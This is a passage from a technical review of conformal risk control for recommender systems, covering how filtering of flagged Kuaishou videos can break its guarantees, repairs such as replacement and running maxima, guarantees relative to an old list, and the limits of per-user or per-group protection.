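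First-view watch time is a sensible choice for this test. When users flagged a video only on the second viewing, they had watched it for half a second on average the first time, and in at least three quarters of cases they had not watched it at all. Requiring some watch time reduced the rate of later flags to nearly zero. Requiring at least half of the video to have been watched raised the rate slightly, which De Toni and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of repeats and a few outliers.

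New users have no history to draw on. De Toni and colleagues suggest asking them to pick some safe videos themselves.

### How people flag videos on Kuaishou

The evidence comes from KuaiRand, a public dataset that covers 27,000 Kuaishou users between 8 April and 8 May 2022. De Toni and colleagues treat "Do not recommend" and "Report" as flags. About 29% of users gave negative feedback during the month, and the analysis keeps only those users. After further filtering, 7,601 users and 56 million interactions remained. The median user had watched 4,623 videos.

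Even these users rarely flagged anything.

| Share of watched videos that the user flagged | Users | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

A user who flags one video in 1,000 flags about one video in every 50 lists of 20. Most lists therefore have a loss of zero, and a small number of users and lists determine the average.

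Leaving out the users who never flag makes the problem look harder than it would be for a service that calibrated on everyone. If 71% of users always have a loss of zero, a limit of 0.1% on the overall average allows an average of about 0.34% among the rest. The service could meet the limit with less filtering, but the users who do flag videos would get less protection.

Flagged and unflagged videos had similar distributions of watch time, measured as a percentage of the video's length, with one peak near zero and another near a full viewing. Maximising watch time will therefore not necessarily reduce the number of unwanted videos shown, which is a good argument for using flags as a separate signal. De Toni and colleagues also suggest that very short viewing can be an early sign of unwanted content. This is hard to reconcile with the similar distributions, since watch time cannot separate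 the two groups if it looks the same in both. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a short first viewing helps to predict a flag on the second viewing.

### What filtering achieved and what it cost

For the experiment, De Toni and colleagues kept only videos that at least one user had watched more than once. This left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and over 3 million interactions. They set the repeat viewings aside as a source of replacements and split the other interactions at random, with 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. Because they split interactions rather than users, the same person could appear in all three parts, so the test mostly measures how well the limit holds for further videos watched by users already in the training or calibration data.

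The experiments tested four models as the source of the filter score. LightGCL and GFormer learn only from positive interactions, while SiReN and SIGFormer also learn from flags. A separate model ranked the videos that passed the filter by predicted watch time. Each list had 20 places, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

The share of flagged videos stayed at or below its target for all four models, under both removal and replacement, when replacements were limited to videos that the user had watched for at least some time. Removal tended to take out more videos than the limit required.

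Both strategies made the lists less accurate. De Toni and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of relevant videos that appear in the list, and by nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant videos near the top. Under removal, nDCG fell sharply as the limit became stricter, because fewer videos were left to show. It fell less under replacement. Recall fell under both strategies, since each can discard new videos that the user would have liked. Part of the loss under replacement may come from a shortcut in the experiment, which ranked repeats by their original watch time instead of predicting how long the user would watch them again.

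At α = 0, no threshold can pass the test, so the method uses its most cautious setting. With that setting, removing items leaves an empty list, and replacing them leaves only repeats, possibly fewer than 20.

The two models that learn from flags needed more replacements than the two that ignore them. De Toni and colleagues suggest that flags are too rare for these models to learn much from. Calibration can still use the flags, because estimating an average takes far less data than learning each person's dislikes.

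Whether the limit held depended on which videos could serve as replacements. When De Toni and colleagues allowed any unflagged repeat, including videos the user had skipped the first time, the flagged share exceeded the limit. The limit held when they also required that the user had first watched more than 0%, 50% or 100% of the video's length. Stricter requirements left fewer replacements, so the results moved closer to those of removal.

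De Toni and colleagues describe the failure as a form of distribution shift, because the lists in the test contained a source of flags that was missing from the calibration. A service could avoid this by calibrating on the lists it will show and counting flags on repeats, which would require records of second viewings. It would also have to check that a list of only repeats meets the limit, since conformal risk control needs at least one setting known to be safe.

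The effect of the filter also varied between users. De Toni and colleagues compared people who flagged less than 0.1% of the videos they watched with people who flagged more. At strict limits, the flagged share fell further for the low-reporting group, while nDCG was similar for both. High-reporting users contribute most of the calibration loss, so they raise the single threshold that applies to everyone. Low-reporting users could have met the same limit with fewer changes to their lists. If the overall average is exactly at the limit and the low-reporting group is below it, the high-reporting group must be above it.

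This weakens the claim that users can choose their own limit and rely on it. The threshold for α = 0.01 limits the average over all users, but the people who choose such a strict setting may well be those who flag the most.

### Removing a good video can raise the flagged share

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Removing items can increase the flagged share of a list, although it cannot increase the number of flagged videos. De Toni and colleagues argue that the share meets the condition because removal cannot increase it, but their own four-video example shows an increase. The table gives the flagged share for a list with four places. In the last two columns, the service also has safe repeats, which it ranks below the new videos.

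| Threshold | Removal only | One safe repeat | Four safe repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Above 1, up to 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Above 5 | 0 (empty list) | 0 | 0 |

Under removal alone, the share goes from 1/4 to 1 and then to 0. A footnote in the paper says that the loss might not be monotone and attributes this to the order in which videos appear. Here, though, the share rises because the list gets shorter, and the order has no effect.

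This pattern might also explain why removal overshot its target in the experiment. If the average share rises before it falls, the first threshold that passes may leave many lists nearly empty.

The example also has a smaller problem at the boundary. The filter keeps videos that score λ or higher, so D stays in the list at λ = 5 and disappears only above it. If every calibration user were like this one, and there were enough of them to allow α = 0.1, every threshold above 5 would pass. The rule would then choose the lower end of that range, 5, where the flagged share is still 1. This is why the theorem requires a right-continuous loss. A service can easily fix the problem by keeping only videos that score strictly above λ, or by choosing from a fixed set of thresholds.

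### When replacement restores the guarantee

De Toni and colleagues state that replacement makes the loss monotone, and they omit the proof because they consider it immediate. But their proposition is false for the whole pool of eligible videos, which is what it covers. With four safe repeats, the flagged share of the pool is 1/8 at low thresholds, rises to 1/5 once the filter has removed A, B and C, and falls to 0 when it removes D.

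Users see only the top k videos. The claim is true for that list under three conditions: the list is always full, users never flag the replacements, and the filter score puts the new videos in the same order as the ranking score.

Suppose all three hold and the threshold rises just enough to remove one new video from the list. That video has the lowest score of the new videos still in the pool, so the next video in the ranking, which takes its place, must be a safe repeat. The list stays the same length and the number of flagged videos stays the same or falls by one, so the flagged share cannot rise.

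The first condition can fail for a user with few safe repeats. In the column with one safe repeat, the share rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when the list shrinks from four videos to two.

The guarantee can fail, even when lists are always full, if the filter and the ranking use different scores. Suppose a list has two places and the ranking puts videos A, B and C first, in that order, followed by safe repeats. The user would flag only C, but the filter gives A the lowest score and C the highest. With no filtering, the list is A and B, and the flagged share is zero. When the threshold removes A, the list becomes B and C, and the share rises to 1/2.

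De Toni and colleagues say the guarantee would still hold if the filter score were the probability of not being flagged and the ranking score were predicted watch time, but their proof does not establish this. It also does not cover their experiment, which used one model for filtering and another for ranking.

The claim is still partly right. If the filter correctly orders each user's videos by their chance of being flagged, any video that enters a full list is less likely to be flagged than the one it replaces. The average risk then falls as the threshold rises, even though the loss may rise for some users. The theorem requires the loss to fall for every user, but a service with a good filter and a lot of calibration data would probably see little harm from the difference.

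### How badly the limit can fail

The limit itself can fail when there are few calibration users and many thresholds to choose from. Suppose a service shows one video at a time, chosen from 100 new videos and one safe repeat. The ranking and filter scores put the new videos in opposite orders, so each step up in the threshold replaces the video on display with the next one. Every user has a 30% chance of flagging each new video, independently of the others.

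With 19 calibration users and α = 0.1, a threshold passes if at most one of them flags the video shown at that threshold. Any one video has about a 1% chance of passing, but the rule tries up to 100 videos and stops at the first that passes. It selects a new video with probability 65%, and the next user flags that video 30% of the time. The expected loss is therefore about 19%, nearly twice the limit. With 10 candidates, it would be about 3%.

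This is a recommender version of a counterexample by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how the failure depends on the sample size. To prevent it, the number of calibration cases must grow with the logarithm of the number of thresholds divided by the square of the gap between the true risk and the limit. In the example, 199 calibration users would make a pass by chance extremely unlikely.

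Real lists should also fail less badly than this, because lists at neighbouring thresholds share most of their videos and so have similar losses. The Kuaishou experiment had thousands of users, so it is not surprising that the limit held there without a valid proof.

### Repairs that change the list or the loss

One simple repair is to pick the top 20 videos by ranking score before applying the filter. The service then replaces each video whose filter score is below λ with a safe repeat, never with a new video from further down the ranking. Raising λ can only replace more of the original 20 with safe repeats, so the number of flagged videos cannot increase. Since the list always has 20 videos, the flagged share cannot increase either. This works with any filter score.

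The drawback is that users see more repeats, because a new video in position 21 can't enter the list even if it passes the filter. But the service needs flags only for the lists it would have shown anyway. Letting in new videos from further down would require knowing how users would have reacted to videos they may never have seen.

If a user has too few safe repeats to fill the list, the service can leave places empty and still calculate the loss by dividing the number of flagged videos by 20. This loss also makes simple removal monotone, if the service picks its 20 videos before filtering and does not refill the list. At α = 0.05, users would see at most one flagged video per list on average. The guarantee is weaker for short lists, because a list whose only video is flagged now has a loss of 0.05 instead of 1.

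Another approach keeps the lists as they are and replaces the loss at each threshold with its running maximum, the highest flagged share that the user would have at that threshold or any stricter one. This maximum never rises as the threshold rises, so the original theorem applies. It is also never smaller than the true loss, so the limit holds for the true loss too. De Toni and colleagues mention this remedy in their footnote.

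The running maximum can be very conservative for short lists. Suppose a list of 20 videos contains one flagged video and the filter removes videos from the bottom up. If the flagged video is in position 5, the running maximum is 1/5, because the filter would at some point leave a list of five that includes it. If it is in position 1, the running maximum is 1. The average over all 20 positions is about 0.18, while the flagged share of the full list is 0.05, so the service would have to filter as if users flagged more than three times as many videos. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend this method only when the loss is already close to monotone, and the flagged share is often far from monotone as videos are removed.

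### Repairs that add a safety margin

Learn then Test does not need a monotone loss, but its safety margin is large compared with the flag rates on Kuaishou. With 5,000 calibration users and a failure probability of 10%, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, even to test a single threshold. More than 95% of the users studied flagged less than 1% of their videos, so this test could not guarantee a limit low enough to matter to them. Tests that use the low variance of the losses would need a smaller margin.

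Testing the settings in a fixed order can also make the procedure miss an acceptable one. In the four-video example, the strictest setting gives an empty list and passes. The next setting leaves only D and fails, so the procedure stops and returns the empty list. It never tests the full list, which has a flagged share of 1/4 and might have been acceptable.

Angelopoulos proved in 2026 that conformal risk control can work without monotonicity if the choice of threshold depends little on any single user. This dependence is measured by leaving out each of n + 1 users in turn, choosing a threshold from the rest, and recording the loss of the user left out. The average of these losses is then compared with the average loss under a threshold chosen from all n + 1 users. If the expected difference is at most β, and the threshold chosen from everyone keeps the risk at or below α − β, then a new user's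 expected loss is at most α. For monotone losses, β is zero with the usual correction, which recovers the original theorem.

Angelopoulos estimates β by repeating this comparison on many resamples of the calibration data. One of his tests limited the share of wrongly marked pixels in images of gut polyps, a loss with the same form as the flagged share. With 500 calibration images, the estimate was about 0.00007, too small to matter. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration cases, where the model could decline to answer, the estimate was 0.006. Without a correction, accuracy in that test fell slightly short of its 90% target. Learn then Test was more conservative in both tests.

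These corrections are much smaller than a Hoeffding margin, but Angelopoulos has no proof that the resampling estimate is reliable, so a service that uses it no longer has a complete finite-sample guarantee. Recommendation lists may also be less stable than the polyp images. A marked region contains many pixels, so its error changes gradually, while removing one video from a short list can change the flagged share a lot. Averaging over thousands of users smooths this out. But if the average risk is close to α at two very different thresholds, for example with no filtering and with almost empty lists, leaving out one user could still switch the choice from one to the other.

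Aldirawi and colleagues avoid having to estimate stability. They prove that, with m possible thresholds and independent users from one distribution, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

When n is large, the measured risk at every threshold is close to the true risk. If the largest gap between the two is D on average, the true risk at a threshold that seems to meet the limit can exceed the limit by at most D on average. To guarantee a limit of α, the service runs the usual rule at α − D. The most cautious setting must also have an expected loss of at most α − D.

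With 100 thresholds, D is 0.056 for 1,000 users, 0.025 for 5,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the usual rule can exceed the limit by an amount of this order. A correction this large is unusable for most limits that would matter on Kuaishou, because with 5,000 users any α below 2.5% would leave a negative target. The ordinary correction for a monotone loss is only about 0.02% at that sample size, so designing the lists to make the loss monotone is far better.

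Experiments by Aldirawi and colleagues show that the margin can shrink the sets. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration cases and a risk limit of 0.15, part of the loss was the share of wrong labels in each set. The usual rule gave an average risk of 0.147 and 1.26 labels per set. The running maximum gave 0.142 and 1.07, and the adjusted rule gave 0.128 and 0.64. Aldirawi and colleagues present the smaller sets as an advantage, but they would be a drawback for a recommender with places to fill.

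A second version of their bound uses the variance of the losses, which helps when flags are rare. Suppose that, at every threshold, users flag each of 20 videos independently with probability 0.3%. The standard deviation of the flagged share is then about 0.012. With 5,000 users and 100 thresholds, the correction falls from 0.025 to about 0.0009, which is still nearly a third of the expected flagged share. This calculation also requires the true variance. Aldirawi and colleagues offer a version that estimates the variance from the data, but it holds only with high probability, and they warn that inserting it into the rule does not by itself prove a limit on the expected loss.

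## Guaranteeing that a changed list is not much worse than the old one

To set a limit on bad items or flagged videos, a service must decide how good a list has to be. With a relative promise, the service compares each new list with the one it already shows, and uses the new list only as often as the measured loss to users allows. People who disagree about what makes an ideal list can often agree that a change should not make the list noticeably worse.

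A relative guarantee also gives the service a setting that is always safe, because keeping the old list causes no loss relative to that list. Showing the new list less often reduces every user's expected loss in proportion, whereas stricter filtering could raise the flagged share.

Platforms already release changes in a similar way. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule at Spotify, which tests changes on a random group of users. Some metrics must improve. Others, called guardrails, must pass a non-inferiority test, meaning that the data rule out a fall larger than a margin set in advance. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might be released only if the test also rules out a fall in podcast listening larger than the margin. Because every guardrail must pass, adding more of them does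 not increase the chance of approving a harmful change, so the guardrail tests need no correction for how many there are.

A guardrail usually applies to the average change, so one user's gain can cancel another's loss. If half of users gain 0.1 and half lose 0.1, the average change is zero. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts only the losses, which in this example average 0.05 across all users.

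### Measuring the loss against the old list

The method's reference list contains the items that an already trained model ranks highest for a user, up to 20 of them. A proposed rule may reorder the list, replace items or shorten it. The same formula scores the utility of both lists. Each relevant item counts as +1 and each irrelevant item as −1, multiplied by a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1) for position r. Dividing the sum by the total weight of all 20 positions gives a utility between −1 and 1.

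The paired gain is the new list's utility minus the old list's utility for the same user. The downside is the size of the gain if the gain is negative, and zero otherwise.

When a rule chooses between several lists at random, the measured downside depends on whether losses are calculated before or after averaging. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a rule that produces a gain of 0.9 half the time and a loss of 0.8 the other half. The method calculates the loss for each possible list before averaging, so gains don't cancel losses and the average downside is 0.4. Averaging first would give a gain of 0.05, and so no downside.

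The method limits a second downside, the fall in recall. In the main experiments, the average downside could be at most 0.02 for utility and 0.01 for recall.

### Choosing how often to show the new list

Calibration sets one activation probability for all users. For each user, the service shows the new list with this probability and otherwise keeps the old one. The service first divides the downsides by an upper limit that it can calculate without seeing any labels, so that the losses l₁, …, lₙ lie between 0 and 1, and it divides the budget by the same number to get α. The basic calibrator then sets the activation probability to

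α(n + 1)/(1 + l₁ + … + lₙ),

or to 1 if the formula gives more. As in conformal risk control, the extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss to the new user. With two downsides to limit, the service calculates a probability for each and uses the smaller.

This formula depends only on the sum of the losses, so it gives the same result for one total loss as for two half-losses. Qiao and colleagues show that partial losses allow a higher probability. Their method, averaged conformal risk calibration (ACRC), replaces each calibration user's loss lᵢ with a random loss that is total with probability lᵢ and zero otherwise. If K is the number of total losses that result, ACRC averages α(n + 1)/(1 + K) over the distribution of K, then caps the average at 1. An intermediate calibrator applies the cap before averaging.

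Their example has two calibration users, each with a loss of 0.5, and α = 0.4, so the numerator is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

| Imagined total losses (K) | Chance | 1.2/(1 + K) | Capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The basic calibrator gives 1.2/2 = 0.6, the intermediate one 0.65 and ACRC 0.7. If the losses were 1 and 0 instead, K would always be 1 and all three would give 0.6.

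The higher probability needs its own proof that the limit still holds. Take n + 1 users, leave out each in turn, and calculate the uncapped probability a₋ᵢ from the losses of the others. The proof rests on the identity

l₁a₋₁ + … + lₙ₊₁a₋₍ₙ₊₁₎ = α(n + 1) × [1 − (1 − l₁)(1 − l₂)…(1 − lₙ₊₁)].

It follows from writing the average of 1/(1 + K) as the integral from t = 0 to t = 1 of the product of (1 − tlⱼ) over the calibration users. If each leave-one-out product is multiplied by the omitted user's loss, the sum of the results is the rate at which the product over all n + 1 users falls as t rises. Integrating that rate gives the total fall, which is the expression in square brackets.

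The bracket is never more than 1, so the average loss over the n + 1 omitted users is at most α. The users are exchangeable, so the new user is equally likely to be any of them, and the new user's expected loss is also at most α. Capping the probability at 1 can only reduce the loss. If three users each have a loss of 0.5, ACRC gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the basic calibrator and a limit of 0.40.

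The difference can still matter with 200 calibration users. Suppose α is 0.02 and every user loses 0.04 with the new list. The service could then show the new list half the time and stay within the limit. The basic calibrator allows 44.7%, while ACRC allows almost exactly 50%. But if eight users lose everything and the other 192 lose nothing, both methods allow 44.7%.

### What the higher probability bought

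Qiao and colleagues tested the calibrators on six public datasets, including ones on short videos, music and films, with three ranking models, each trained five times. In each of 40 random splits, they set aside 200 users to fit the models used for the proposed changes, then used 400 others to select a rule, 200 to calibrate it and the rest to test it. To compare calibrators, they kept the selected rule fixed and changed only the calibrator.

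ACRC raised average utility by 0.0102 over the basic calibrator and by 0.0083 over the intermediate one. Compared with the basic calibrator, it also raised the average utility downside from 0.0111 to 0.0125 and the recall downside from 0.0045 to 0.0050, but both stayed well within their limits. ACRC therefore uses more of the permitted loss, which is worthwhile only if the new lists are better on average.

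The gain varied widely across the six datasets. It was 0.036 on KuaiRec, a short-video dataset, about 0.012 on each of two others, and below 0.002 on the remaining three. Without KuaiRec, the average gain would be about half as large. On the music data, the basic calibrator already showed the new list nearly all the time, so ACRC could add little. Qiao and colleagues finalized their method before downloading the sixth dataset, Jester, and found a gain of 0.011 on it, which makes it less likely that they had tuned the method to the data.

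They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the average size of the downside, not the chance that a user loses something or how much any particular user loses. It also averages over possible calibration sets. In a separate check of three models on two groups of users, one model's measured utility downside was 0.0206 in one group and 0.0202 in the other, slightly above the limit of 0.02.

The experiments used only items with feedback in the datasets and were based on the assumption that a user responds to an item the same way wherever it appears in the list. A live test, like those Spotify runs, would record how people respond to the new list itself. The offline calculation seems most useful for deciding which changes to test live and how many users should see them at first.

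### Changing decisions only where it matters

A single activation probability does not depend on who is likely to lose. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that selects which cases to change. It starts with an existing decision rule that breaks a risk limit too often, and is designed to keep as many of that rule's decisions as possible. For each case, a model estimates how much switching to a fallback decision would reduce the chance of a violation. The system switches only where this estimate reaches a threshold, and calibration picks the highest threshold that meets the limit.

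In a test on chest X-rays, each decision received a penalty from 0 to 10, and a penalty of at least 7 counted as a violation. The existing rule produced violations in 4% of cases, above the limit of 2%. Ordering more tests never received a penalty that high, so it served as a safe fallback. The method met the limit by changing 6% of decisions, and the average penalty rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Ordering more tests for everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

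The guarantee is exact under exchangeability if the fallback can never cause a violation. Otherwise, the loss may both rise and fall as the threshold increases. In that case, Joshi and colleagues prove only that the excess risk is at most a constant times (log n)/n, under further conditions and for large sample sizes n.

A recommender could get the exact version by reversing the roles, treating the new list as the existing rule and the old list as the fallback. A violation would occur when the new list scores worse than the old one by more than a set amount. The old list can never violate this limit, so the service could show it to the users with the highest predicted losses. The guarantee would then limit the share of users whose loss exceeds the set amount, but not the average loss.

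The evidence on whether targeted switching beats random switching is mixed. In one X-ray test without a safe fallback, random switching had to change 22% of decisions to meet a 10% limit, while targeted switching changed 9%. But when Qiao and colleagues compared ACRC with SCoRE, a method that uses predicted risk to decide which users get the new list, ACRC's average utility was higher by 0.017. Choosing users by predicted risk added less than 0.001 to SCoRE's utility, far less than ACRC gained by showing the new lists more often. ACRC also caused more downside (0.0125 against 0.0094), so part of its advantage came from using more of the same downside budget. Targeting depends on predicting individual losses, which may be harder for film tastes than for X-rays.

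### Limiting how far a new policy can move

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from an old policy but limits absolute risk, and the old policy must itself meet that limit. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the old policy shows a certain film 2% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, β = 5 caps the probability at 10% before rescaling. A very small β reproduces the old policy, and a large one leaves the new policy almost unchanged.

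The system uses each policy's probability of taking each recorded action to reweight past outcomes and estimate the risk at any β. It starts with the smallest β and raises it as long as the estimate, with an allowance for the unknown new case, stays at or below α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one calibration case were different. This bound holds on average over contexts, and only while the mix of contexts stays the same. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

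In those experiments, the method kept the rate of constraint violations near a 20% limit on three data-selection tasks. Prinster and colleagues did not test a recommender, and applying the method to one could be difficult. A service that always shows its top 20 items collects no data on other lists, so the old policy would need some randomness. With a large catalogue, the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities of showing a given list could also be extreme.

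### When the old list is bad

A relative guarantee is weak if the old list is harmful. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments on KuaiRand, the dataset used in the study of flagged videos, one ranking model's old lists had an average utility of −0.51. With full lists, this means that only about a quarter of the position-weighted space went to videos that users clicked. The complete ACRC procedure raised utility only to −0.50.

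PerK, the method from *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* that chooses a list length for each user, reached −0.16 with the same model by showing much shorter lists. On KuaiRand, its recall downside was 0.31 to 0.35 across the three ranking models, more than 30 times the limit of 0.01. Whether the shorter lists are better depends on how much users mind missing videos they would have clicked, but the relative limit rules them out for most users either way.

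The same limit could slow the removal of harmful content. If upsetting videos attract clicks in the old feed, and the service treats clicks as a sign of relevance, removing them counts as a loss. A service should first check the old list against an absolute standard, as conformal policy control requires.

### Small losses over many releases

Permitted losses can also add up if each release becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a service allows an average utility downside of 0.02 per release, and each new version lowers utility by 0.2 for the same 10% of users and raises it by 0.03 for everyone else. The average downside is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so every version meets the limit and, ignoring sampling error, the service can show it to everybody.

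| Releases | Utility for the 10% | Utility for the 90% | Average utility | Downside against previous list | Downside against first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.320 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.327 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.341 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.355 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

After five releases, the downside relative to the first list is five times the limit. A guardrail on average utility would not detect this, because the average rises with each release.

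Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem in updates to medical software. They call it bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. In one simulation, an update could be up to 5 percentage points worse than the version it was compared with on each of two measures of diagnostic accuracy. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures fall far below their starting values.

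Comparing every update with the first version prevents that, but poor updates could still pass if the software had already improved enough to stay better than the first version. This happened in a second simulation, where the software improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. Feng and colleagues instead require each update to pass against every version approved so far, and they limit the expected number of bad approvals within a set period. This controlled bio-creep in the simulations without blocking many good updates. The proof assumes that the patient population does not change.

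This remedy doesn't carry over exactly to recommenders. The relative guarantee relies on a fallback with zero loss, and no single list is sure to have zero loss against every earlier one. The first list, for example, has zero loss against itself but may be worse than the third version for some users.

A service could instead set a total budget for a series of releases and divide it among them. If users' judgements stay the same, a user's loss against the first list cannot exceed the sum of their losses at each step, so the average loss would stay within the total budget. But this requires much more calibration data. Spreading a budget of 0.02 over ten releases leaves 0.002 for each. If a loss can be as large as 1, a service with 200 calibration users could show a new list at most 0.002 × 201, or about 40%, of the time, even if none of those users lost anything. To show the new list to everyone,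 it would need 499 calibration users with no losses.

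## Whether an average over users protects each user

Most of the limits described so far apply to an average over users, which can be low even if a few users have a very bad experience. Suppose a video service promises that users will flag at most 1.5% of the videos it shows. For 95% of users the flagged share is 0.5%, and for the other 5% it is 20%. The average is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%, so the service keeps its promise. Someone in the larger group sees one unwanted video in every ten lists of 20, while someone in the smaller group sees four in every list. If everyone watches the same amount, the smaller group gets about two thirds of all the unwanted videos.

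More calibration data would not help, because the service already knows the average accurately. Everyone has the same threshold, so low losses for some users allow high losses for others. Gaps this large occur in practice. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, applied ordinary conformal risk control to images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. When they grouped the images by difficulty, the average in the worst group was 39%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25.

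A bound on the average risk gives large groups some protection. If the overall risk is at most α, a group that makes up a share p of users can have a risk of at most α/p, since otherwise that group alone would push the average above α. With α = 1.5%, the limit is 30% for a group that makes up 5% of users, and a group of 1.5% or less has no protection.

By the same calculation, the service could keep the risk at or below 1.5% for every group of at least 5% of users, whoever is in it, by setting the overall limit at 0.05 × 1.5% = 0.075%. That would require at least 1,333 calibration users and far more filtering for everyone.

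### Why no method can protect every individual

A conditional guarantee would limit the risk for each user, given everything the service knows about them. This is a stronger promise than a marginal guarantee, which averages over users. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman on prediction intervals for a numerical outcome. If a method gives conditional coverage for every data distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length for almost all users whose exact features have zero probability of recurring.

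Suppose a new user's exact features match nobody in the calibration set. People with those features might behave like similar users, or they might dislike everything that similar users enjoy. The data are consistent with both, so a method that must work in either case has to allow for the worst one. A recommender might then have to show the whole catalogue to avoid missing anything, or return an empty list to avoid showing anything unwanted.

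One compromise is to protect every group that makes up at least a share δ of users. Barber and colleagues prove that this is hardly any easier than protecting each user. A service can do this by running the ordinary method with an error rate of αδ, as in the calculation above, and essentially no method does better. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the service would need intervals with 99.5% coverage instead of 95%.

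Their proof first shows that a method that protects every large group defined by features must also protect every large group defined by features and outcomes together. One such group, B, is "users who will rate this film far lower than their features suggest". They draw a huge pool of cases from inside and outside B, and consider a population made up only of that pool, with B at its real share. If features vary continuously, no two cases in the pool have the same features, so a list of the features of B's members identifies them exactly. This makes B a group defined by features in the imagined population, so the guarantee must cover it there. A calibration set and a new case drawn from such a large pool will almost never include the same case twice, so they look almost exactly like draws from the real population. The guarantee must therefore also hold for B in the real population.

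Now let B be the share δ of cases that the method is most likely to miss. The method can miss at most a fraction α of them. If all its misses are in B, its overall error rate is at most αδ, so it must be as cautious as the ordinary method at that rate. (The exact bound allows for a small saving from sometimes returning an empty set at random.)

The difficulty extends beyond prediction intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean, and a user's expected loss given their features is a conditional mean.

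The result by Barber and colleagues depends on features that almost never repeat, so it leaves some options open. If a service knows only each user's country and age band, many people share each combination, and the service can calibrate separately for each combination. It can also calibrate on one person's history, as Kagita and colleagues did, if that person's next choice resembles their earlier ones. If similar users behave similarly, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but that guarantee is not distribution-free.

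### A separate limit for each group

The simplest remedy is to choose groups in advance and run conformal risk control separately in each. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that the expected loss in every group is then at most that group's limit if the loss is monotone. Flagged shares are not always monotone.

The usual minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration users now applies to each group separately, so each group needs 66 users for a limit of 1.5% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. Aldirawi and Guo prove that if a group has too few users, any valid non-random rule that uses only that group's data must choose the most cautious setting, even when none of those users had a loss.

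The table gives the size of a random sample that would contain, on average, the minimum number of users from a group.

| Group's share of all users | Sample for a 1.5% limit | Sample for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 132 | 1,998 |
| 5% | 1,320 | 19,980 |
| 0.1% | 66,000 | 999,000 |

These are minimums. A service can reduce the total by recruiting more of its calibration users from small groups, because each group's calibration only requires users who are typical of that group.

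Aldirawi and Guo point out that their guarantee requires limits fixed in advance, so loosening the limit for small groups after counting the users in each group would need a separate proof.

Setting a separate limit for each group can redistribute harm without reducing it. In the video example, a 1.5% limit for each group would bring the smaller group's flagged share down from 20%, but the service could relax the filter for the larger group until its share rose from 0.5% to 1.5%. The average would then be slightly higher than before. This still seems much fairer, but a service that wants to reduce total harm would need a stricter limit for the larger group. Each group's limit also applies to an average, so a minority within the group can still be badly served.

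### Overlapping groups and weighted averages

People belong to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no traits create 1,024 combinations. A 1.5% limit for every combination would require 66 calibration users in each, which is at least 67,584 in total, even if users were evenly spread.

Aldirawi and Guo avoid this by calibrating each original group as a whole. If the groups are defined by user traits, each user gets the most cautious threshold of any group they belong to. A new user who is also a teenager would get the stricter of the new-user and teenager thresholds. Extra caution cannot increase the loss, so the limit still holds in both groups, although some users get more filtering than one of their groups needs.

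When groups overlap, the average loss over all users can exceed the limit set for each group. Suppose two groups together include everyone, and half of each group's members also belong to the other. If the shared members have no losses and everyone else has a loss of 20%, the average is 10% in each group but 13.3% overall. The service can fix this by adding "all users" as another group.

Barber and colleagues also show how to protect large numbers of overlapping groups, such as every neighbourhood of similar users above a certain size. The width of the intervals depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For neighbourhoods defined by distance in a space of d features, this is d + 1. The intervals are close to the best available of their type if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(ln n)², where n is the number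 of calibration cases. With δ = 5% and 100,000 cases, this quantity is about 38, so a handful of features might be manageable but 64 per user probably would not be. This is only a rough guide because the theorem includes an unspecified constant.

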